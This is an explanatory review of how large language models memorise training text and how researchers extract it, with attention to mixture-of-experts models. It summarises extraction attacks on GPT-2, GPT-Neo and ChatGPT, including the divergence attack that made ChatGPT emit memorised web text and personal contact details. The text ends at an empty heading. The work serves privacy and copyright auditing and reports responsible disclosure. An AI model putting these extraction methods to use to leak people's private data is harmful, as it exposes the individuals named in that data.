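# Training-data memorisation and extraction in large language models, and whether sparse experts change the risk

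## How language models store text, and what sparse experts are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, trained on a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, facts and the usual structure of a news story, but some is specific. Given the right opening words, a model may reproduce a passage from its training data word for word, occasionally for hundreds of words. Most experiments on this behaviour have used models that apply all of their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to every piece of text. Most of the large open models released in 2026 instead contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. Few experiments have directly examined whether this design changes how much training text a model keeps, or how much of it someone can extract.

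### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model documents, compares its predictions with the token that follows at each point, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. Later stages train the model on example answers and human ratings.

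Pretraining can lead a model to copy text verbatim because it favours anything that lowers prediction error, whether that is learning how English works or learning that one particular sentence follows another. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that how strongly a model memorises a passage depends on several factors, including the model's size and how often the passage recurs in the data.

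Turning forecasts into text takes a rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Users and developers can adjust the draw. The model first computes a raw score s(v) for each token v, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

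probability of v = e^(s(v)/T) / (sum of e^(s(u)/T) over all tokens u)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, tokens are drawn from the model's own distribution. A higher T flattens the distribution, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from them.

### The probability of a whole passage

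Because the model forecasts one token at a time, the probability of a longer continuation is a product. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, define the generation probability of a continuation y₁, y₂, …, yₙ after a prompt p as

q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where q is the next-token distribution after the sampling rule has done its work. The number therefore belongs to a model, a prompt and a sampling rule together. Change any of them and it changes.

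The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, so small reductions per token add up quickly. Research in this area often uses continuations of 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and appears in more than half of all attempts. At 0.9 per token, which is still high, the probability falls to about 0.005, or one attempt in 194. At 0.3 per token, which is reasonable for ordinary prose, it is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. A single unlikely token can reduce the probability as much as many slightly uncertain ones. With 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.1, the passage has a probability of about 0.06.

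The usual test for memorisation is discoverable extraction. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, then prompts the model with the prefix and checks whether it continues with the true suffix. Some versions require an exact match, while others allow a small, stated number or share of edits. Most studies have run the test once per passage with greedy decoding, which takes little compute and gives a yes-or-no result.

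That answer can mislead. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The model ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but second for the next one. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token and diverged from the suffix, so the test recorded a failure. With top-k sampling (k = 40, T = 1), the same model had a 16.2% probability of producing the entire suffix. The opposite can also happen. If each token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding produces the suffix every time, since each token ranks first, but plain sampling produces it only about eight times in a trillion.

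Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes or no with a count of attempts. If a suffix has generation probability P, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. To reach a chance of p, a user needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − P)

attempts. For the Pythia passage, a 90% chance takes 14 attempts. For the passage at 0.9 per token it takes 446, which is tedious by hand and trivial for a script. Nobody has to generate all those outputs to find P, either: a tester with access to the model's probabilities can feed in the true suffix and multiply the numbers.

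### Storing, extracting and recognising text

Memorisation is the encoding of a specific training sequence in a model's weights, so that the model gives that sequence unusually high probability. Extraction is getting a model to output a memorised sequence by prompting it. A model can memorise a sequence that no known prompt reliably extracts, so Cooper and colleagues do not treat a failed extraction as evidence that a text was absent from the training data. A capable model can also complete a stock phrase it has never seen, so a claim of memorisation requires a comparison with matched controls, which are similar texts from outside the training data.

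Researchers measure memorisation by the text they can extract from a model's outputs. Defining it by the text stored in the weights would be unworkable, according to *SoK*, a survey of memorisation (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), because applying that definition would amount to working out everything the model has learned. Measuring from outputs tends to undercount, because better extraction methods may later recover more text.

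A model can also reproduce training text when nobody is trying to make it do so. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), a paper for a legal audience, uses the term "regurgitation" when a model generates an exact or nearly exact copy, whatever the user intended. A plainer name is "unprompted reproduction", though there is usually a prompt of some kind, just not one meant to extract training text.

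Membership inference requires less than any of this. Someone who already has a text tries to decide whether it was in the training data, typically from how well the model predicts it. Success shows that the model retains something about the text, but not what it retains, and may not recover even one sentence.

People concerned with privacy, copyright or model quality need different items from this list. A leaked credit card number can do harm even if the model rarely generates it. One correct output in several hundred attempts may be enough, because a thief can check the number elsewhere. Membership in the training set can itself be sensitive. If the set consisted of one clinic's patient letters, knowing that a certain letter was in it would reveal that its subject was a patient there. People can also use membership inference to check whether a company trained on their writing.

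The copyright dispute is partly about where the copying takes place. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed GPT-4 outputs that ran for hundreds of words and differed from its articles only in scattered places. The newspaper had prompted the model with the openings of those articles, from a sentence to several paragraphs long. OpenAI called this misuse and said it was not typical user activity. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint, saying one could find the newspaper's lead article in a toothpick if one read the toothpick in a sufficiently elaborate way.

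Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that memorisation happens in training, before anyone uses the model, and that a model which has memorised a work is itself a copy under copyright law. They take no position on whether such a copy infringes. The toothpick argument has force when the prompt supplies the passage, for instance by asking the model to repeat it, but much less when the prompt is an ordinary opening and the model supplies the rest.

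Cooper and Grimmelmann call a text memorised when it is possible to reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. This differs slightly from the probabilistic definition. A 50-token passage with a generation probability of one in a trillion might be far more probable than comparable unseen text, and so memorised in the statistical sense, even though in practice no user would obtain it by asking. Whether it also meets their legal definition depends on how one reads "possible". They also distinguish the model from the system around it. An output filter can stop a product from showing a memorised passage without changing the weights, so a chat product's failure to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

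Memorisation makes a model's abilities harder to judge because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, a correct answer to a test question looks the same whether the model worked it out or recalled it. They also list benefits of memorisation, and a model needs some form of it to quote a poem correctly or know a capital city.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

Nearly all modern language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token passes through the layers as a long list of numbers called its hidden representation. In a standard layer, attention lets each token draw on information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the feed-forward block holds a large share of the layer's parameters.

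The feed-forward block may also hold much of the text. One line of research interprets the block as a memory, in which the first weight matrix acts as a set of keys that respond to patterns in the input, and the second as the values those keys retrieve. *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026) extends this interpretation to experts. Other interpretations are possible, and attention weights could store information too, but this one gives a reason to suspect that redesigning the feed-forward block could affect memorisation.

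A dense model has one feed-forward block per layer and uses all of its parameters for every token. In a sparse model, here meaning a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller feed-forward blocks take its place, and these are the experts. A small learned component, the router, selects the ones that will process each token. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, write the output of such a layer as

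y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

Here h is the token's hidden representation, Eᵢ(h) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(h) is the weight on that expert's contribution. (This k has nothing to do with the k in top-k sampling.)

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two for each token. The router, usually a single matrix multiplication, gives the experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token. The layer runs only the first two experts. A softmax over their scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer adds their outputs in those proportions. The next token gets new scores and may use different experts. Every expert layer has its own router, so experts are chosen again for each token at each of these layers.

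Designs differ. OLMoE, an open model released with its training data (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*), applies the softmax to all the experts before discarding any. In the example, the weights would then be 0.64 and 0.24, which no longer add up to one. Some models also have shared experts that process every token regardless of the router.

During training, a token updates only the experts that the router selects for it (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*). A passage in the training data therefore directly changes only some of the experts, along with the parts of the network that all tokens share. Without intervention, a router may also send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained, so developers commonly add a penalty for uneven loads or correct the router in some other way.

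Li traces the idea to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, in which a gating network blended the outputs of several experts. All the experts usually ran on every input, so computation grew in proportion to their number. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few experts the gating network ranked highest, which allowed a network to grow without a matching rise in computation per token.

### Total and active parameters

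A sparse model therefore has two sizes, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses for one token. OLMoE stores 6.9 billion and uses 1.3 billion. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, stores 46.7 billion and uses 12.9 billion. Running OLMoE takes about as much computation as running a dense model of one billion parameters, according to Muennighoff and colleagues, but it needs the memory of a model of seven billion, because any expert may be needed next.

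Li gives an approximate formula for the relation. With N routed experts in a layer, of which each token uses k,

active ≈ parameters outside the experts + (k/N) × parameters in the routed experts + parameters in shared experts

Neither OLMoE nor Mixtral has shared experts, so their published sizes are enough to calculate how many parameters are in experts and how many are elsewhere. Mixtral uses two of eight experts, and the formula puts about 45 billion of its parameters in experts and 1.6 billion elsewhere. Its total is 46.7 billion, rather than the 56 billion that "8x7B" suggests, because the experts share everything outside the feed-forward blocks. OLMoE uses eight of 64 experts, which gives about 6.4 billion parameters in experts and 0.5 billion elsewhere. In both models, more than nine-tenths of the stored parameters are in experts.

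Sparsity is the ratio of total to active parameters. Within an expert layer, it is the number of experts divided by the number used per token, which is higher because it leaves out the parameters that every token uses.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 3.6 | 8 | 2 |
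| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 5.3 | 64 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 23 | 128 | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | 896 | 16 |

The lower two rows describe an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and one that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026. Both are several times sparser than the models that researchers can most easily study.

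Most large open models are now sparse. In Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, as of late November 2026, 71 of the 93 entries dated 2026 are sparse, and the largest dense one has 33 billion parameters. The gallery is curated and counts some closely related models separately, so the exact share means little, but selection is less likely to explain the absence of any large dense model. In SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*, which lists the open models on which the firm benchmarks inference speed, 14 of the 17 entries are sparse. Public evidence on closed models is thinner and older. Muennighoff and colleagues describe Google's Gemini 1.5 as sparse and OpenAI's GPT-4 as reportedly sparse.

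Larger dense models tend to memorise more text, but a sparse model's size can be measured by its total parameters or by the active parameters it uses for each token. The amount of text it stores could follow either measure or something between the two. If it follows active parameters, OLMoE should store about as much as a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters; if it follows total parameters, about as much as one of 6.9 billion. The gap is wider for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 27 times as many total parameters as active ones. The active count includes only the parameters used for one token, but a passage contains many tokens. Over a 50-token suffix, each of OLMoE's expert layers makes 400 selections among 64 experts, so the passage as a whole may use most of them.

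It is also unclear whether tests designed on dense models remain valid on sparse ones. A sparse model outputs next-token probabilities just as a dense one does, so a tester can compute a generation probability in the same way. But some sparse systems cap the number of tokens that an expert can process, and tokens over the cap skip it. In such a system, the next-token probabilities for one prompt could depend on what other text the computer is processing at the same time, so the generation probability would no longer depend only on the model, the prompt and the sampling rule. The router's choices are also a trace of the input that a dense model does not have, and a test of outputs ignores them.

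## The first extraction attacks, on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) looked for passages of training text that GPT-2, a dense model OpenAI released in 2019, had memorised. Until then, many researchers had assumed that large language models would leak very little of their training text. They associated leakage with overfitting, in which a model predicts its training data much better than new text, and the largest models hardly overfit. GPT-2's training loss (its average prediction error) was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text, but an average can hide a small number of passages that the model predicts almost perfectly.

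The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit, making about 12 full passes (epochs) through the data. GPT-2 was a convenient target because the model and the pages were already public, which limited the harm an attack could do. OpenAI had never released the dataset itself, so the researchers could not look up the answers. They restricted themselves to submitting text and reading token probabilities, without inspecting the weights.

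### Generate, then rank

The attack has two stages: draw a large number of samples from the model, then sort them by how likely they are to contain memorised text. In the simplest version, the researchers gave GPT-2 nothing but a start-of-text marker, drew 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each with top-k sampling (k = 40), and sorted them by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log pᵢ over the n tokens)

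Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i given the preceding tokens. Perplexity is the probability of the whole text raised to the power −1/n, where n is the number of tokens, which makes long and short texts comparable. A text with a probability of 0.9 at every token has a perplexity of 1.11, and one with 0.3 at every token has a perplexity of 3.33.

The samples with the lowest perplexity included the full MIT software licence and the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. Several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of those guidelines. Most of the false alarms repeated one phrase over and over. Low perplexity means that text is easy to predict, which can happen for reasons other than memorisation.

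The researchers therefore changed both sampling and ranking. To get more varied samples, they tried starting at a temperature of 10 and lowering it to 1 over the first 20 tokens, because a high temperature throughout would make the model stray from any memorised passage it had begun. They also tried prompting with five to ten tokens from unrelated web pages. To improve ranking, they compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was, such as its size after compression with zlib, a standard program. Looping text compresses to almost nothing, so zlib helps separate it from text that GPT-2 finds probable but zlib cannot shrink, for which memorisation is a likely explanation. Other signals compared the perplexity of the largest GPT-2 with that of its two smaller versions, or the perplexity of a text with that of its lower-case copy. The last signal was the lowest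 perplexity in any 50-token window, which was meant to catch a memorised fragment inside ordinary prose.

Combining three sampling methods with six ranking methods gave 18 lists of candidate texts. The researchers took 100 candidates from the top 1,000 of each list and searched the web for exact matches. OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data. The table shows how many of each 100 were confirmed as memorised.

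| Ranking signal | Plain top-k samples | Falling temperature | Prompts from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowest 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with lower-case copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |

The researchers drew 600,000 samples, checked 1,800 and found 604 distinct memorised examples. This gives a lower bound of about 0.1% of the samples, because they did not check the other 598,200.

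Most of the 604 memorised samples were dull, including 109 news stories, 79 log files and error reports, and 54 licences and similar notices. Another 46 named individuals outside the news, and 32 held contact details, split evenly between businesses and private people. One sample contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. The researchers also found text that had since disappeared from its original web page. They recovered an entire file of 1,450 lines by continuing from one fragment of source code.

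### Strings from a single document

Carlini and colleagues introduced k-eidetic memorisation to distinguish memorised text that is common, such as a licence, from memorised text that is rare, such as a phone number. A string is extractable if there is some prefix after which it is the model's most likely continuation of that length. It is k-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most k training examples. This k is unrelated to the k in top-k sampling. Memorisation at small values of k is more worrying, because text found on only one or two pages is more likely to be private.

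For GPT-2, an "example" is a whole web page, however often the string occurs on it. The paper lists nine random-looking strings with k = 1, each occurring between 10 and 311 times on its one page. GPT-2 was trained for about 12 epochs, so even the string that occurs ten times appeared roughly 120 times during training. GPT-2 therefore did not learn these strings from a single exposure, although the result is often summarised, correctly, as the extraction of text from just one document.

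The researchers used one page in the training data to test how repetition and model size affect memorisation. The page listed Reddit links, some of them hundreds of times because many users had commented on the same thread. The researchers prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the common beginning of these links and drew 10,000 continuations from each. The paper lists 13 of the links. The largest model produced all ten that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred less often. The medium model produced four, and the smallest none. When the researchers added the six random characters that identify each thread to the prompt and searched more thoroughly for likely continuations, the medium model produced four more links and the smallest produced one, which occurred 359 times.

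The amount extracted also depended heavily on the prompt. Greedy decoding gave 25 correct digits of pi after "3.14159" and 799 after "pi is 3.14159".

### Three curves from GPT-Neo

An attack that starts from the model's own samples can show that memorisation exists, but it is a poor way to measure how much there is. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead started from known training text and ran the discoverable-extraction test on GPT-Neo, a family of dense models from the research group EleutherAI. The models have 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the largest is also known as GPT-J. All four were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, web pages, code and other text.

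Testing the whole Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the researchers tested a sample. Because a purely random sample would contain hardly any heavily repeated text, they grouped sequences into narrow bands by how often each was duplicated. At each length from 50 to 500 tokens, they drew up to 1,000 sequences from each band, for about 500,000 in total. The suffix was always the last 50 tokens, and only an exact match under greedy decoding counted.

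This sample deliberately over-represents repeated text, so its percentages describe a trend and not the share of the Pile that a model has memorised. Within it, the extractable share rose in a straight line with the logarithm of model size:

extractable share ≈ constant + 19 percentage points × log₁₀(parameters)

Each tenfold increase in model size adds 19 percentage points to the share of sequences completed, so each doubling adds about 5.7. The 1.3-billion model completed about 40% of the sequences, and the line predicts about 53% for the 6-billion model. The fit is nearly perfect, but it rests on four models, and the trend cannot continue indefinitely because the share cannot exceed 100%. If sparse models followed the same line, going from OLMoE's active parameter count to its total would add about 14 points.

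Larger models are also better at guessing text they have never seen, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection, as a control. The 1.5-billion-parameter version completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases, and the rate did not grow with model size as it did for GPT-Neo. Better guessing therefore explains little of the GPT-Neo curve. Larger models also do not memorise everything that smaller ones do. In one count, the 6-billion model had memorised 4,070 sequences that the 2.7-billion model had not, but lacked 1,426 that the smaller model had memorised.

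The extractable share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, over sequences that occurred between two and about 900 times. Going from 10 copies to 20 therefore raises the share by as much as going from 400 to 800. The models rarely reproduced text with only a few copies, but the rate never fell to zero.

The third curve plotted extraction against prompt length. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prefix and 65% after 450 tokens. A logarithmic curve through those two results rises about ten percentage points each time the prefix doubles, which gives roughly 43% at 100 tokens. Longer passages were no easier to extract when the prefix stayed the same length, so the effect comes from the prompt. A company could therefore make extraction harder by limiting prompt length, but an auditor checking what a model has memorised needs long stretches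 of the training text.

The rates were much lower on a more representative sample of the Pile. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence, the 6-billion-parameter model produced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time, compared with 4% for the smallest GPT-Neo and 2% for GPT-2. The researchers estimated from these results that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from GPT-2.

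The trends held less clearly in other model families. Meta trained its OPT models on deduplicated data that only partly overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT had memorised a smaller fraction of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo had. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or to the difference in the data. The same uncertainty would affect any comparison between a dense and a sparse model trained on different data.

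The duplication curve has a related weakness, because text that occurs often on the web also tends to be simple or formulaic. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning how many times, from 0 to 256, each passage, biography or test question appeared in the training set. They trained dense models of one and eight billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to more memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set.

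### Deduplication and its limits

If repetition drives memorisation, the obvious remedy is to delete the copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that C4, a widely used collection of web pages, contained a 61-word sentence from a wedding-design advertisement more than 60,000 times, even after one round of cleaning.

The researchers built two tools to remove duplicated text. The first joins all the documents into one string and sorts every ending of that string alphabetically, which puts endings that begin with the same passage next to each other. The tool can then remove any repeated stretch of at least 50 tokens. The second estimates how many five-token sequences two documents share and drops one of the pair if they are nearly identical. This catches pages generated from a template, which may differ only in a city name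 or a date. The first tool removed about 7% of C4's tokens, and the second removed about 3% of its documents.

Lee and colleagues then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version, and drew 100,000 samples from each without a prompt. After one epoch, 1.9% of the tokens from the first model belonged to a 50-token stretch copied from the training data. The figure fell to 0.19% after near-duplicate removal and 0.14% after exact-match removal. Training on the cleaned data did not reduce the models' general ability to predict text.

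When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a page that had duplicates, the original model nearly reproduced the true continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on cleaned data did so less often, but still more often than they did for pages without duplicates. Carlini and colleagues retested these models in 2022 and found that removing exact matches had cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2% for text that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, but had made no difference for text that occurred more than about 100 times. They suspected that the filters had missed many altered copies.

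Altered copies of a passage also contribute to its memorisation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten versions of a passage in the training data and measured how well a membership-inference test could recognise it. The test's score is the chance that it ranks a passage from the training data above one from outside. The score was 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 with four tokens changed in each altered copy. A few changes spread evenly through a passage can get it past a filter that looks for a run of 50 identical tokens.

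Deduplication was already common by then. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper on a later EleutherAI model, reports that every publicly known larger model except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either used it or had too little documentation to tell. However, deduplication removes only repetition within the dataset. OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data, then trained the model on the remaining text 12 times. Such repetition of the whole corpus matters again for sparse models.

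### Text seen only once

Both early studies left open whether a model can memorise a text from a single exposure. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, argue that it can, and that ordinary tests may not detect it. They studied Pythia 1B and Amber-7B, two dense models whose developers had published the order of the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They selected passages that occurred once and zlib could not compress by more than about a fifth. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model with 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the true ones.

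Most of these passages never looked memorised, but a few did, and their edit counts rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall drift towards forgetting. Some needed more than 50 edits at one checkpoint and fewer than ten at a later one, although the model had not trained on them again in between. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorisation. They also recovered such passages by adding a little random noise to all the weights, repeating this 200 times and keeping the best output. The same procedure failed on passages the model had not yet seen. Drawing 200 samples at each of four temperatures from the unaltered model did not recover the hidden passages. The hidden passages had noticeably lower loss than the others, so an auditor can check for them with much less computation than adding noise requires.

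Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that apparent memorisation after one exposure is often reconstruction. They examined the rarest passages that Pythia 6.9B appeared to have memorised and sorted them by hand. In 54%, the text followed a template and the prompt supplied the variable part, and 21% were variants of other texts. The rest continued an obvious pattern or combined common ones. In some cases, a checkpoint from before the model had seen the passage could already produce it. Huang and colleagues also inserted new passages once each into Pythia's training data and continued training for 200 steps. At its peak, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced an average of only 12 tokens, even though the training batches were smaller than those Pythia's developers had used, which made memorisation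 easier. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reaches the same conclusion about single exposures.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 12-token figure is an average over 16 inserted passages, so it could easily miss something that happens to a small fraction of texts. The examples that Duan and colleagues print include an automatic reply from an Ubuntu chat-room bot and a website's disclaimer. Both kinds of text recur with small changes, but their filter counted only exact matches of at least 30 tokens as repeats. They also chose the hidden passages because a later checkpoint produced them, which would favour formulaic text. A stronger control would use unseen passages that a later checkpoint also came to produce before training on them. Wei and colleagues, who controlled the timing of their insertions, found that models can forget text that stops appearing.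 It seems safe to say that a model rarely memorises ordinary prose after seeing it once in training. It is still unclear whether this sometimes happens and the memory then becomes hidden.

### Does better ranking help?

The 2020 attack owed much of its success to its ranking signals, and researchers have since proposed many that are more elaborate. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested whether these help when the attacker already has a prefix and wants its true continuation. For each of 1,000 prefixes from the Pile, they generated 20 candidate suffixes with GPT-Neo 1.3B and ranked them in 11 ways. Choosing the candidate with the highest probability was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best of the other methods. Model size mattered far more. With ranking by probability, success rose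 from 19.8% on the smallest GPT-Neo to 70.6% on the largest.

This does not overturn the GPT-2 result, because the two attacks rank different things. In 2020, the researchers had to compare unrelated texts, and a licence or repetitive text could outrank a phone number merely because it was more predictable. Ranking 20 continuations of one prompt mostly avoids that problem. The success rate is also a poor guide to typical training text. Although each sequence occurs only once in the Pile, the benchmark's creators chose sequences that were fairly easy to extract, and some may be formulaic in the way Huang and colleagues describe.

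Membership inference was more useful for judging whether the top-ranked candidate was correct. Al Sahili and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong answers. Plain probability then accepted 37% of the correct ones, and the best alternative, which compares the suffix's probability with and without its prefix, accepted 41%.

The signal may do more good earlier in the process. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, apply it to every token as the model generates. They score each candidate token v as

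score(v) = 2 × p(v) / (1.5 × r(v) + 0.5)

where p(v) is its probability under the target model and r(v) its probability under a much smaller one. Suppose the target gives a common word 0.45 and the true next word 0.35, while the small model gives them 0.40 and 0.02. Greedy decoding picks the common word. The scores are 0.82 and 1.32, so the new method picks the true one.

On Pythia 6.9B, greedy decoding reproduced 10.5% of ten-token suffixes in full. In another 19%, one or two tokens differed from the model's top prediction, and the new method recovered some of these suffixes. Without matched controls, the results don't show how many of the correct tokens the model had memorised and how many it could have predicted anyway, so Chen and Shokri go too far in describing all of the 89.5% of suffixes not reproduced in full as partially memorised.

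## Extraction from ChatGPT and other deployed chat models

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are base models, which have only been pretrained. Given the opening of a news story, they continue it. The chat products that most people use have been trained further to answer questions and decline some requests, and the usual tests recover far less training text from them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues investigated whether this further training removes memorised text or only makes it harder to extract in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023).

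### Why a chat model looks safer

Part of the difference is formatting. A chat product places the user's message inside a template, and the model starts writing only after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A user can ask the model to continue a passage, but cannot make it start writing from the middle of one, as the discoverable-extraction test does. Training the model to refuse some requests adds another obstacle. In one example, Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the opening of a passage about the BBC that it had memorised and asked it to continue. It replied that they had not provided complete information about the number of staff.

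They then adapted the 2020 attack to chat by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model of the time, random scraps of web text and asking it to continue. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens they collected belonged to a passage of 50 tokens or more copied from the web. The figure was 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, a much weaker model, and 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a close relative that continues text instead of conversing. Chat training seemed to have cut copying by a factor of about 40.

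### Matching outputs against the web

OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr and colleagues needed other text to compare with ChatGPT's outputs to count copies. They automated the web search that Carlini and colleagues had done by hand in 2020 by combining four public collections of training text, including the Pile, into a nine-terabyte corpus. They indexed it with the sorting method that Lee and colleagues had used to find duplicates. Building the index and running all the comparisons took three weeks on one large machine.

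An output counted as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appeared in the corpus. To choose that length, the researchers examined news articles too recent to be in the corpus. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. This threshold makes chance matches in ordinary prose very unlikely. It is less effective at excluding predictable text that a model could generate without having memorised it, and the matches did include alphabetical lists of countries and sequences of dates.

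The corpus also lacked much of the web text that ChatGPT reproduced. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150, while the automatic comparison with the corpus had found only 70.

The training data of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo is public, which allows a comparison between an attacker who knows none of the training text and a tester who has all of it. Discoverable extraction, the standard test, had already identified 5,010 memorised sequences in one set. After generating several hundred billion tokens, the attack produced 1,799 of these, just over a third, along with 618 memorised sequences that the test had missed.

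### The divergence attack

The attack that worked on ChatGPT used a certain kind of repetitive request to make the model drift out of its conversational style, which Nasr and colleagues call divergence, and produce text that resembled random web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied training data. The researchers suspect that the repetition acted like the marker that separates documents in pretraining, after which a model starts a new text unrelated to what came before.

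The researchers spent $200 in usage fees and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. Others were paragraphs from novels, whole poems, code and personal contact details. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that the researchers could trace to the corpus.

Nasr and colleagues also estimated how much more they could have extracted with a larger budget. They used the Good-Turing method, which estimates how many items remain unseen from the number seen only once. More than 93% of the recovered passages had appeared only once, which suggests that many more remained, and the method gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They think the true total is closer to hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. That figure is little better than a guess, because it assumes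 that ChatGPT would follow the same curve as GPT-Neo as the outputs accumulate.

In a follow-up test that bears more directly on the effect of chat training, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced and ran discoverable extraction on them, prompting the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% exactly and came within five tokens on another 4%. By the usual standard, more than 90% of the passages would count as not memorised, even though ChatGPT had already reproduced all of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75% from the same prompts.

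Chat training had changed which prompts made the model output memorised text, but had not removed that text from the model. The exact percentages apply only to long passages that ChatGPT had already produced, so they are weak evidence about its training data in general. These passages are still the right ones for checking whether a test can detect memorisation that is known to exist.

The researchers discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank OpenAI for working with them to mitigate the vulnerability, but do not describe the change. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried, though Google has since run its own divergence tests on Gemini. Blocking one kind of request does not remove memorised text from the weights, so another kind may still extract it.

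### Whole books from four products

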